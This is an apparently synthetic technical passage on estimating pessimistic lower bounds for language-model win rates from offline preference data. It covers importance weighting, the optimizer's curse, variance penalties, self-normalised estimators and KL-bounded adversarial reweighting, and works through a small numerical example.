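# Pessimistic lower bounds on preference objectives, estimated from finite data with a KL-bounded adversary

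## Preference data, importance weights and constraints

A pessimistic lower bound on a preference objective is a deliberately low estimate of how often people would choose one language model's answers over another's. Developers compute it from a fixed collection of past human judgements. They require this estimate, rather than their best guess, to meet a set standard, because a model can look acceptable on the judgements used to train it but fall short once people use it. The idea comes from statistics and from offline control, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from logged data alone. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) use it in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* to tune language models towards several goals at once. In their method, MOPO, the low estimate is the worst value that an imagined adversary can produce by giving some data more weight and some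 less, within a limit on how far the reweighted data may differ from the original.

### Tuning a model on comparisons

After pretraining, a language model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completes "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then continues with text about internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Developers correct much of this by asking people which of two answers is better, because most people find that easier than writing a rule for what makes an answer good.

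*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes a three-step method. First, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Second, the contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt, and the researchers used the comparisons between every pair in a ranking to train a reward model, a second network that scores an answer higher the more likely people are to choose it. Third, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model, by trial and error, to get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting from the model they had started with. The contractors agreed with one another on about 73 per cent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues consider this high, but it also means that a single label is a noisy measure of what people in general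 prefer.

Preference tuning is now one part of a longer process. Lambert lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the format of questions and answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates online tuning, in which developers gather new comparisons as the model changes, from offline tuning, in which they have only one existing dataset. Offline tuning is common because comparisons are expensive, but it is harder to check because developers can't ask raters to judge the tuned model's answers.

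A policy, π, assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. A language model is a policy because it can produce different answers to the same prompt on different runs. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before preference tuning. The comparison policy, μ, supplies the answers that raters compare other answers against, and may be the same model as π_ref.

### More than one objective

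Raters can judge the same pair of answers by more than one criterion. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues collected two separate datasets at Anthropic. For the first, crowdworkers asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For the second, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The two goals conflict when someone asks for help with something harmful, such as planning a bank robbery. A model could avoid harm by refusing every request, but it would then be useless. When Bai and colleagues trained a preference model mainly on one of the datasets, it did much worse than chance on the other.

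Their own remedy was to mix the datasets, which worked fairly well, and better in larger models. But a mixture, like a weighted sum of scores, fixes the relative weight of each goal, so a large enough gain in helpfulness can offset a loss in harmlessness. The weights are also hard to interpret. Agnihotri and colleagues ask what a user would mean by wanting "0.6 helpful, 0.4 safe". They maximise one primary objective and keep each secondary objective above a threshold b. A threshold is easier to interpret than a weight, but somebody still has to choose it, and Agnihotri and colleagues concede that its exact value is unknown in practice.

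### Win rate

Each record in the dataset holds a prompt x, an answer y from π_ref, an answer y′ from μ and one label per objective, which is 1 if the rater chose y and 0 if the rater chose y′. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) models the label as a Bernoulli variable that is 1 with probability p(y ≻ y′), the share of people who would choose y. The label is random because it depends on which person does the rating.

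The win rate of a policy on one objective is the probability that its answer beats an answer from the comparison policy. For a single answer y, write q(y) for the average of p(y ≻ y′) over answers y′ from μ. For a single prompt, the policy's win rate is then

win rate(π) = Σ_y π(y) q(y),

and with many prompts one averages this over them. A policy that competes against an exact copy of itself wins half the time, so a threshold of 0.5 amounts to the demand that the new policy be no worse than μ on that objective.

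In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove that win rate is the only evaluation of a model from comparison data that meets two conditions, up to an increasing transformation of the individual probabilities. First, for one prompt and one fixed pair of answers, the evaluation must rise with the probability that people choose the model's answer. Second, it must weight each case in proportion to how often the prompt comes up, how often the model gives that answer and how often the opponent gives its own. Ranking accuracy, a common measure of whether a model orders logged pairs as the raters did, fails the second condition because the model may almost never produce either answer.

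A small case shows what is at stake. Suppose that a prompt has only three possible answers, that the secondary objective is harmlessness, and that training for helpfulness has moved the policy towards answer C:

| Answer | Probability under π_ref | Probability under the new policy | True secondary win rate q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

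The reference policy has a secondary win rate of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.54. The new policy has a rate of 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.42. Only the reference policy meets a threshold of 0.5.

### The constrained problem

The penalty for drift needs a measure of distance between policies, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

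The KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is zero when the two policies are equal and grows as π puts more probability on answers that π_ref rarely gives. In the three-answer case it is 0.2 ln(1/3) + 0.3 ln 1 + 0.5 ln 5, or about 0.585. Swapping the two policies changes it to about 0.498.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wrote the problem for a single objective as the maximisation of win rate minus τ times this divergence, where τ, the regularisation strength, sets the price of departure. Agnihotri and colleagues add the thresholds:

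maximise over π: primary win rate(π) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

subject to: secondary win rate_k(π) ≥ b_k, for every secondary objective k.

At τ = 0.1, the penalty on the new policy in the example is about 0.06, so the new policy must win about six more primary comparisons per hundred than the reference policy to score higher overall. At τ = 1, the penalty is larger than any possible gain over a reference policy with a primary win rate of 0.5.

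Maximising the win rate, rather than the reward score that Ouyang and colleagues used, keeps the penalty effective even when people always prefer the same answer, because a win rate cannot exceed 1. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry assumption, under which each answer has a score and the difference between two scores fixes the probability that one answer beats the other. If people always choose y over y′, that difference has to be infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that the best policy under the usual score-based objective then never gives y′, however large τ is, so the penalty no longer restrains the policy. Small samples make this likely. When 80 per cent of people prefer y, three raters will all choose it about half the time, and the data will look unanimous.

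### Judging a new policy on old answers

The constraint concerns answers from the new policy, while the labels concern answers from the old one. Importance weighting bridges the two. The importance ratio of an answer is its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy:

ρ(y) = π(y) / π_ref(y).

Multiplying and dividing each term of the win rate by π_ref(y) changes nothing:

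Σ_y π(y) q(y) = Σ_y π_ref(y) ρ(y) q(y).

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the reference policy, and the dataset holds a sample of exactly those. Each label is a coin toss whose mean is the preference probability, so it can stand in for q(y). This gives the point estimate, the average of ratio times label over the N records:

estimated win rate = (1/N) Σ_i ρ(y_i) · label_i.

This estimate is right on average for a policy chosen without looking at the labels. But training uses the labels to choose the policy, so the estimate tends to be too high.

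*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an importance ratio for the whole pair, with one factor for the first answer, y, and another for the second, y′. When the opponent in the evaluation is the same policy that supplied y′ in the data, the second factor equals one, so only the first answer needs a ratio. This holds only if the two answers were sampled independently of each other. If the collectors had paired answers because they were very different, for example, the ratio would depend on the joint distribution of the pairs, which cannot be recovered from samples of each policy alone.

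The correct denominator of ρ also depends on which model wrote y. In an appendix, Agnihotri and colleagues take y from π_ref and y′ from μ, as above, but in their main text both answers come from μ. In that case the denominator would be μ(y), and the two accounts agree only if μ and π_ref are the same model. In real datasets, the starting model may have written neither answer. Bai and colleagues gathered their comparisons mostly with Anthropic's own 52-billion-parameter models, so when someone tunes a different model on those data, ρ as defined here is an approximation of unknown quality.

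The estimate also requires coverage, meaning that the reference policy must give positive probability to every answer the new policy can give. Suppose the new policy gave a fourth answer, D, one time in five, and the reference policy never gave it. No record would contain D, its ratio would require dividing by zero, and the average over the data would omit a fifth of what the new policy does. Agnihotri and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the two policies give positive probability to exactly the same answers. This is stronger than the estimate needs, because an answer that the new policy has dropped gets a ratio of zero.

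Language models normally satisfy the condition in theory, because they assign a nonzero probability to every string of text. In a finite dataset, though, an answer with a probability of one in a million is effectively missing. Schweisthal and colleagues measured how quickly useful data run out under best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a scoring function picks one. A larger N takes the policy further from the reference model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they tracked the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would be as informative as the weighted ones. It was 3,973 at N = 1, roughly 25 at N = 256 and near 10 at N = 512, where 99.5 per cent of the prompts had zero weight. The experiment used task rewards rather than pairwise labels, but the arithmetic of the weights is the same.

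In the three-answer case the policies overlap completely, and the ratios are still uneven. Suppose the developer has 100 comparisons, in which the answers from π_ref happen to turn up exactly as often as their probabilities predict:

| Answer | Importance ratio ρ | Comparisons | Wins on the secondary objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 60 | 36 |
| B | 1 | 30 | 15 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The usual formula for effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives about 35 here, so the weighting alone loses roughly two-thirds of the information. The unweighted share of wins, 56 in 100, can't replace the weighted estimate because it estimates the reference policy's win rate. A and B won exactly as often as their true win rates predict. C won five of its ten comparisons, when its true rate of 0.3 predicts three. Five or more wins would happen by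 chance about 15% of the time, but each of C's labels has fifteen times the weight of one of A's.

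## Why weighted estimates overstate a policy's value: 2006 to 2020

For the 100 comparisons above, the point estimate of the new policy's secondary win rate is (36 × 1/3 + 15 × 1 + 5 × 5) / 100 = 0.52. This is above the threshold of 0.5, although the true win rate is 0.42. Errors like this occur partly because the estimate is noisy, since a few records of rare answers carry most of the weight. The estimate is also biased upwards if the developer chose the policy because its estimate was high. Better estimators reduce the noise, but this bias persists unless they remove the noise entirely.

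### A policy fixed in advance

If the developer had settled on the policy before seeing any labels, the estimate would be unbiased, averaging 0.42 over many datasets. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, give the formula for how widely such estimates scatter. For labels that are 0 or 1 it becomes

variance of the estimate = (1/N) · ( Σ_y π(y) ρ(y) q(y) − V² ),

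where V is the policy's true win rate. Each answer counts in proportion to its importance ratio. In the example, A adds 0.04 to the sum, B adds 0.15 and C adds 0.75, so C supplies 80 per cent of the total while appearing in a tenth of the records. Subtracting 0.42² leaves 0.76, and the standard deviation of an estimate from 100 records is 0.087. For the reference policy, whose ratios all equal 1, it would be 0.050. The developer needs about three times as many records to judge the new policy equally well.

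In practice the developer doesn't know q and has to estimate the variance from the same records. The terms (ratio times label) in those records have a standard deviation of 1.08, which gives a standard error of 1.08 / √100 = 0.108. The true win rate is less than one standard error below the estimate, so these data were not good evidence that the policy met the threshold.

Checking the standard error would have helped here, but it can also mislead. If C had lost all ten of its comparisons, the estimate would have been 0.27 with a standard error of only 0.034, and the true value would have been more than four standard errors away. Large weights on winning answers make the estimated variance large, so an estimate from a dataset that happens to lack them looks precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis demonstrate this by using runs of 100 tosses of a fair coin to estimate a quantity for a coin that lands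 heads 70 per cent of the time. The estimated standard deviation stays fairly small up to a million runs, even at sample sizes where the actual error is large. Long answers from a language model resemble these runs, because small differences in the probability of each word multiply.

The usual confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, also assumes the estimate is roughly normally distributed. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016), which tests these methods on advertising logs, warns that this assumption probably fails when the largest weights are big relative to the number of records.

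### A policy chosen for its estimate

Developers choose a policy after seeing the labels. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Write V̂ for an estimate and V for the true value. Let "chosen" be the option with the highest estimate and "best" the one with the highest true value. Then

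V̂(chosen) − V(chosen) ≥ V̂(chosen) − V(best) ≥ V̂(best) − V(best).

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than the best one, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than the chosen one. The truly best option does not depend on the data, so the last difference averages zero. Therefore the first difference, the overestimate, averages zero or more.

The size of the overestimate depends on how many options there are and how much their true values differ. Ben-Haim reproduces Smith and Winkler's simulations for options of equal true value with independent, normally distributed estimates. The average overestimate is 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the options differ in true value, because the highest estimate is then more often due to a higher true value than to error, but it shrinks more slowly than Smith and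 Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, corrected from 0.22 (Smith and Winkler, 2007), even though the decision maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time.

The same thing happens with the rare answer C. If A and B win exactly as often as expected, they contribute 0.27 to the estimate, and each win for C adds 0.05. The policy passes if C wins at least five of its ten comparisons, which happens with probability 0.15. Suppose there are ten such prompts, each with its own 100 comparisons and a rare answer whose true win rate is 0.3, and training can move the policy towards any of the ten rare answers. The chance that at least one of them wins five or more comparisons is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80. The rare answer with the most wins has 5.3 on average, which gives an estimate of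 0.53, while the policy's true win rate is 0.42 on every prompt. That overestimate is 1.58 standard deviations, close to Smith and Winkler's figure for ten options.

A threshold selects in this way even with only one candidate. In the datasets where the policy passes, its estimate averages 0.54, because it passes only when C has been lucky. This is why Agnihotri and colleagues treat the two kinds of objective differently. They tolerate errors in the primary estimate as long as it ranks policies correctly, since training uses it only to find improvements. A constraint compares the estimated value with b, so an overestimate of 0.1 can admit a policy that should have failed.

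Real training considers far more than ten policies, but the overestimate does not grow in proportion to their number. Smith and Winkler point out that positive correlation between the estimates reduces the overestimate. If all the estimates rise and fall together, choosing the highest adds no bias. Two policies that differ by one small training step have nearly the same ratios on the same records, so their estimates have similar errors. Policies that favour different rare answers have errors that are closer to independent.

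In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the decision maker combines each estimate with a prior belief about how good the options are likely to be, which pulls extreme estimates towards the prior mean. Ben-Haim asks where the prior should come from. In the example, a prior centred on a win rate of 0.5 would leave C's estimate of five wins in ten unchanged. Only a decision maker who already expected rare answers to do badly would choose a prior that corrects the error.

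### Penalising uncertain estimates

Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, dealt with the same problem in search engines and advertising systems, whose logs record how users responded to what the system showed and nothing about what it could have shown instead. They argue that an unbiased estimate is not enough for learning, because its variance differs greatly between policies. A policy close to the one that produced the logs has a reliable estimate, while one that favours rarely logged choices has an erratic one, and a search for the highest estimate will tend to find the second kind. They propose choosing the policy with the best conservative bound. They minimise a loss, so their bound is an upper one. For a win rate it becomes a lower bound, and the rule is

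maximise over π: estimate(π) − c · standard error(π),

where c sets the strength of the penalty. At c = 1 the new policy in the example scores 0.52 − 0.11 = 0.41, and the reference policy scores 0.56 − 0.05 = 0.51. If the developer compared these scores with the threshold, only the reference policy would pass, which is the right answer.

The rule comes from a theorem that holds for every policy in a class simultaneously, so it accounts for selecting a policy from that class. The theorem's penalty includes a term that grows with the logarithm of the class's size, measured by how many policies it takes to approximate all the others. Its constants are too large for small datasets. For the 100 comparisons, at 95 per cent confidence and with only one policy in the class, the theorem subtracts about 5 from a win rate that can't exceed 1. Swaminathan and Joachims keep the form of the penalty but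 set its strength by trying several values on held-out data. This improves the choice of policy, but the true value is no longer guaranteed to lie above the bound.

They tested the rule on four datasets in which each item can have several correct labels. For each dataset, they trained a weak logging policy on 5 per cent of the data, used it to label the training items four times, and recorded only how many labels were wrong. On TMC, a dataset with 22 possible labels, the logging policy made 3.445 errors per test item. A policy trained on the weighted estimate without the penalty made 2.808, and their algorithm POEM, which adds the penalty, made 2.197. A model trained on all the correct labels made 1.189. POEM's advantage was statistically significant on all four datasets over ten runs, but on one of them, LYRL, the error rates were 0.918 and 0.921.

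### Clipping and self-normalising

Another approach is to change the estimator by clipping, which replaces every ratio above some limit M with M. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2019) describes M as a balance between variance and bias. A low limit reduces the estimate's variance but moves its average further from the true value. With M = 2 in the example, the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 0.087 to 0.045, but its average over many datasets falls from 0.42 to 0.33. More data will not correct this bias. If C had a true win rate of 0.6, the new policy's would be 0.57, but the clipped estimate would still average 0.39, and the new policy would be rejected.

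Clipping biases the estimate downward here, which is the cautious direction, but only because a label of 1 marks a win. If the developer instead recorded defeats as 1, estimated the defeat rate with the same clipping and subtracted it from one, the result would average 0.63, above the true win rate of 0.42. Swaminathan and Joachims make the same point about losses, and before clipping they shift the losses so that none is positive.

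In a second paper, *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, also published in 2015, Swaminathan and Joachims identified a kind of overfitting that has little to do with the labels. The importance ratios in a dataset should average about 1, but training can raise the estimate by increasing this average, and a policy can do that just by repeating the logged answers. In their example there are k inputs and k possible outputs, and the logging policy picks each output with probability 1/k. A policy that always repeats the logged output has a ratio of k on every record. If each input occurs only once in the data, this policy's estimated loss is −k or lower, while the best possible policy has a true loss of −2. They call this propensity overfitting, where the propensity is the probability that the logging policy gave to the logged choice. A language model that memorised one logged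 answer per prompt would get an estimated win rate far above 1 in the same way.

Their repair is to divide by the sum of the ratios instead of by N:

self-normalised estimate = Σ_i ρ(y_i) · label_i / Σ_i ρ(y_i).

The self-normalised estimator is a weighted average of the labels, so it always lies between 0 and 1, and adding a constant to every label adds the same constant to the estimate. It has a small bias, which disappears as the data grow. On TMC, with the losses shifted to be positive, POEM learned to avoid the logged data. Its ratios averaged 0.000 and it made 17.305 errors per item, worse than random guessing. With the self-normalised estimator, the ratios averaged 0.941 and the errors fell to 2.079 per item.

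A self-normalised learner could still need the variance penalty. On TMC, it made 2.072 errors with the penalty and 3.609 without it. The latter was slightly worse than the 3.442 of the logging policy it was meant to improve on. On Yeast, another of the four datasets, the penalty made no significant difference.

Self-normalisation also depends on coverage. It assumes that the ratios average 1 over many datasets, which is false if the new policy gives answers that the reference policy never gives. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains that moving probability away from the logged data then shrinks the denominator and raises the estimate. The plain estimate omits an unlogged answer such as D in the earlier example, but the self-normalised estimate in effect gives D the average win rate of the policy's other answers, however harmful D may be.

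Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, favour a different correction, which subtracts a baseline β from every label before weighting and adds it back afterwards. They prove that, with the best β and a large enough dataset, its mean squared error is no higher than that of self-normalising. They still regard self-normalising as a convenient default for very small samples. The table applies each method to the example, using large-sample approximations for the self-normalised estimator.

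| Estimator | Estimate from the 100 comparisons | Average over many datasets | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.087 |
| Clipped at M = 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.045 |
| Self-normalised | 0.52 | about 0.42 | 0.081 |
| Best additive baseline (β = 0.28) | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.079 |

The last two corrections do not change the estimate. The ratios in this dataset already average exactly 1, so there is no propensity overfitting to correct. The whole error comes from C's lucky labels. A check on the effective sample size would not detect this error either. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) recommends rejecting an estimate when the effective sample size is below 1 per cent of the records. That rule would reject the estimate for the best-of-256 policy that Schweisthal and colleagues measured, at 0.6 per cent, but would accept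 the one in this example, at 35 per cent.

### Why a KL penalty is not an error bar

The penalty on KL divergence from the reference policy reduces the error. The divergence is the average logarithm of the importance ratio under the new policy, so a policy with a small divergence can only rarely give answers with very large ratios. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that accurate estimation takes about exp(KL(π ‖ π_ref)) records if the logarithm of the ratio stays close to its average. In their coin example, this is about 3,700 runs.

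This rule gives an order of magnitude, and Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to derive error bounds for practical use. In the three-answer case the divergence is 0.585 and the rule gives about two records, yet even 100 records can't reliably separate 0.42 from 0.5. The error depends on whether the developer has 100 comparisons or 100,000, whether C won three times or five, and whether training considered one policy or a million, but the divergence is the same in all of these cases.

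The divergence reflects only part of the ratios' effect on the variance. The variance depends on the average ratio under the new policy, while the divergence depends on the average of the ratio's logarithm, which rises much more slowly. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that exp(KL) never exceeds the average ratio and that the gap between them has no limit. A policy could match the reference policy except that it gives one answer 1 per cent of the time instead of once in a million. Its divergence would be only 0.08, but its average ratio would be about 101, against 2.9 for the policy in the earlier example. A dataset of 100 records will almost certainly not contain that answer, and the estimate will then be off by about 0.01 at most. If the answer appears once and wins, that record adds 100 to the estimated win rate. Such errors are too rare to matter much for a policy fixed in advance,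 but training on the labels favours policies whose estimates are inflated in this way.

In Agnihotri and colleagues' problem, the KL penalty is part of the objective, where a good primary win rate can offset it, and the constraint still uses the secondary estimate of 0.52 without correction. Raising τ would keep the policy closer to the reference and reduce the error, but it would also rule out policies that really are better on both objectives. To protect the constraint, the developer has to lower the estimate that goes into it, for instance by using the lowest value an adversary could produce by reweighting the data within a KL limit.

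## Lower bounds from a KL-bounded worst case: 1988 to 2020

Two general methods for getting an interval from a single sample long predate language models, and both reweight the records. In the bootstrap, an analyst draws a new dataset of the same size from the original, with replacement, so some records repeat and others drop out. The analyst does this thousands of times and takes the interval from the spread of the resulting estimates. For the 100 comparisons above, the point estimate is 0.52 and the 5th percentile of the resampled estimates is about 0.35.

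Empirical likelihood, which Art Owen introduced in 1988, uses a search instead of random draws. For each candidate value of the mean, the analyst finds the weights on the observed records that produce that mean and make the sample as likely as possible. The candidate stays in the interval if the sample is nearly as likely under those weights as under equal ones. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, recount Owen's main result that, at the true mean, twice the logarithm of the ratio between the two likelihoods follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom in large samples. The analyst can therefore take the cut-off from a standard table without estimating a variance. Both ends of the interval are weighted averages of observed values, so an interval for a quantity that can't be negative never goes below zero, whereas a mean minus two standard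 errors can.

The logarithm of Owen's likelihood ratio equals N times a KL divergence between the equal weights and the new ones. His interval therefore contains every average obtainable by reweighting the data within a KL limit, and its lower end is the worst case an adversary could reach. Duchi and colleagues extend the theory to a wide family of divergences, including the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, the version used below.

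### Deriving the bound

Write v_i = ρ(y_i) · label_i for the contribution of record i, so that the point estimate is the plain average of the v_i. The adversary replaces the equal weights 1/N with weights q_i and solves

minimise over q: Σ_i q_i v_i

subject to: Σ_i q_i ln(N q_i) ≤ ε and Σ_i q_i = 1.

The left side of the first constraint is the KL divergence of the new weights from equal weights.

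The Lagrangian turns both constraints into prices, χ for the divergence and η for the requirement that the weights sum to 1:

L = Σ_i q_i v_i + χ ( Σ_i q_i ln(N q_i) − ε ) + η ( Σ_i q_i − 1 ).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each q_i is zero:

v_i + χ ( ln(N q_i) + 1 ) + η = 0.

Only v_i and q_i differ between records, so ln(N q_i) must equal −v_i/χ plus a constant. The requirement that the weights sum to 1 fixes the constant:

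q_i = exp(−v_i/χ) / Σ_j exp(−v_j/χ).

The adversary gives each record a weight that falls exponentially with the record's contribution to the win rate. If χ is very large, the weights are almost equal and the result is close to the point estimate. As χ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the records with the smallest contribution, which are the defeats.

Putting these weights back into the Lagrangian cancels the terms in v_i and leaves a problem with a single unknown:

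lower bound = max over χ > 0 of { −χ ln( (1/N) Σ_i exp(−v_i/χ) ) − χε }.

This dual problem has the same value as the original because the original is convex and equal weights fall strictly within the divergence limit. It is also much easier to solve, because it has only one unknown, while the adversary's problem has one per record. Every χ gives a value at or below the true worst case, so if the developer stops before finding the best χ, the result is too low, never too high. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* contains the same derivation for losses, where the adversary raises the estimate and the signs in the exponents are positive.

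### The example at a radius of 0.0135

For the 100 comparisons and a radius of 0.0135, the best χ is about 5.2 and the bound is about 0.36. The adversary's weights are:

| Records | Number | Contribution v | Weight as a multiple of 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeats, any answer | 44 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Wins for A | 36 | 1/3 | 1.02 |
| Wins for B | 15 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Wins for C | 5 | 5 | 0.41 |

Most of the change falls on C's five wins. The data had five wins and five defeats for C, and the reweighting makes them equivalent to 2.1 wins and 5.4 defeats, a win rate of 0.28. C's true win rate is 0.3. The reweighting doesn't use that true rate. It reduces the weight of C's wins because a small change in those weights lowers the estimate most. Luck in the same records had also done the most to raise the estimate.

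For a small radius there is a formula that needs no search. Let m be the mean of the v_i and s² their variance. When χ is large, the logarithm in the dual is close to −m/χ + s²/(2χ²), so the quantity to maximise is close to

m − s²/(2χ) − χε.

This is largest at χ = s/√(2ε), which gives

lower bound ≈ m − √(2ε s²).

In the example the variance is 1.17, so the approximation is 0.52 − √(2 × 0.0135 × 1.17), or 0.34. This is lower than the exact bound of 0.36 because the approximation understates the divergence needed to cut a weight by more than half, and the adversary cuts the weight on C's wins by that much. The gap grows with the radius and with the size of the largest ratios.

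The formula also connects the adversary to Swaminathan and Joachims's rule of subtracting a multiple of the standard error. The standard error is s/√N, so the KL bound subtracts about √(2εN) standard errors, here 1.64. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* proves that the match is exact for small radii if the limit is on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in the weights. The variance penalty of 2015 was therefore already a worst case over reweighted data, although Swaminathan and Joachims derived it from a different argument.

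### When the bound is a confidence bound

Any positive radius gives a number below the point estimate (unless all the contributions are equal), but only some radii give one that lies below the true win rate with a known probability. The average of many independent records is roughly normal, so a one-sided 95 per cent bound should be 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. Setting √(2εN) equal to 1.645 gives

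ε = 1.645² / (2N) = 2.71 / (2N),

which is 0.0135 for 100 records. The figure 2.71 is also the 90 per cent quantile of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. Duchi and colleagues point out that a one-sided bound needs the 90 per cent quantile and not the 95 per cent one, because an interval that misses 10 per cent of the time misses 5 per cent of the time on each side.

Published versions of this radius differ by a factor of two, and someone who copies one without its convention will get a different level of confidence. Duchi and colleagues set the radius to a chi-squared quantile divided by N, but they scale their divergences so that small changes count twice as much as in the ordinary KL divergence. The equivalent radius for the ordinary divergence is therefore the quantile divided by 2N. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a method for putting confidence intervals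 around the value of a policy, follows the same convention in its theorem, but its algorithm uses the ordinary divergence and halves the quantile. Its intervals are two-sided, so at 95 per cent it uses 3.84 in place of 2.71, and the radius for 100 records would be 0.0192.

*Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* gives the quantile without dividing it by 2 for the ordinary KL divergence as well. *COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same worst case to train controllers, also omits the division. This makes the bound much more conservative than necessary. With 100 records and a nominal level of 95 per cent, the radius becomes 0.038, the bound lies about 2.8 standard errors below the estimate, and its one-sided coverage is about 99.7 per cent.

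The guarantee holds only in the limit of many records, but in the example it is fairly accurate at 100. Suppose A and B win exactly as often as expected, and chance decides both how often C appears and how often it wins. The exact bound is above the true win rate of 0.42 only if C wins at least seven comparisons, which happens in about 3 per cent of datasets, compared with the nominal rate of 5 per cent.

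The guarantee also requires a finite variance, correct importance ratios and independent records. Preference records are often not independent. When a contractor for Ouyang and colleagues ranked nine outputs, the ranking gave 36 comparisons that shared answers, a prompt and a rater. For dependent data, Duchi and colleagues show that coverage depends on the ratio of a single record's variance to a larger variance that includes the correlations. If every record appears twice, a developer who counts 200 records will use half the correct radius, and coverage will fall from 95 to about 88 per cent.

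Even when every condition for coverage holds, the lower bound can lead a developer to reject a good policy. The reference policy in the example won 56 of its 100 comparisons and has a true win rate of 0.54, but at a radius of 0.0135 its lower bound is 0.48. With a threshold of 0.5, the developer would correctly reject the other policy but wrongly reject the reference policy. If the reference policy won exactly 54% of its comparisons, it would need about 420 comparisons to pass.

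### A policy chosen on the same data

All of this assumes that the developer chose the policy before seeing the labels. The optimizer's curse applies to lower bounds as well as estimates. In the earlier case of ten prompts, where training can favour any of ten rare answers, any single bound is too high in 3 per cent of datasets, but the highest of the ten is too high in about 27 per cent.

A uniform guarantee fixes this because, with 95 per cent probability, the bound is below the true win rate for every policy in the class at once, including whichever one training selects. With ten candidates, the developer can get this guarantee by allowing each bound to fail only 0.5 per cent of the time, which requires a radius of 6.63/(2N), or 0.033. The required radius grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of policies.

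Another way is to make the radius large enough for the true distribution of records to lie within it. The worst case then can't exceed the true win rate of any policy, because the adversary could choose the true distribution. The three-answer example has only six kinds of record, a win and a defeat for each answer, so Duchi and colleagues' result for averages of several quantities uses a chi-squared distribution with five degrees of freedom. This gives a radius of 11.07/(2N), or 0.055, and a lower bound of 0.24 for the new policy. The larger radius lowers the bound by another 0.12 but lets the developer search over every policy.

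This second approach doesn't work for language models. The adversary can only reweight logged records, so the KL ball can contain the true distribution only if every possible record appears in the data. *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization* acknowledges this and limits the stronger guarantee to distributions with finitely many outcomes. Most possible answers to a prompt will never appear in any dataset, so no finite radius is large enough.

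*Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) constructs a problem, for a given KL radius, in which the decision optimised on a sample has a true loss above its supposed upper bound with probability 1. The class of decisions is so flexible that, for practically any sample, some decision does well on all the sampled points and worse everywhere else. The problem is artificial, but a model with billions of parameters fitted to a few thousand comparisons has some of the same freedom.

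At the other extreme, selection matters little. Duchi and colleagues prove that the variance approximation holds for all decisions in a class at once if the class is compact and the losses vary smoothly within it. They also prove that the optimised bound covers the best achievable value if the best decision is unique. With enough data, the chosen policy is then close to that decision, so selection has little chance to favour policies whose estimates are high by luck. How far a training run is from this regime depends on how many genuinely different policies it can reach relative to the number of records, which can't be determined from the radius.

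Dai and colleagues also prove a finite-sample guarantee using the chi-squared divergence. Its radius includes a term that grows with the complexity of the functions their method fits, multiplied by the logarithm of the sample size. They found this radius conservative and used the large-sample radius in their experiments. The theorem covers only the functions fitted to evaluate one given policy, so a search over policies would need a further allowance.

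### Ratios that must average one

The adversary in the derivation has more freedom than it should. Under the reference policy, the importance ratios average exactly 1 whatever the labels are, because

Σ_y π_ref(y) ρ(y) = Σ_y π(y) = 1.

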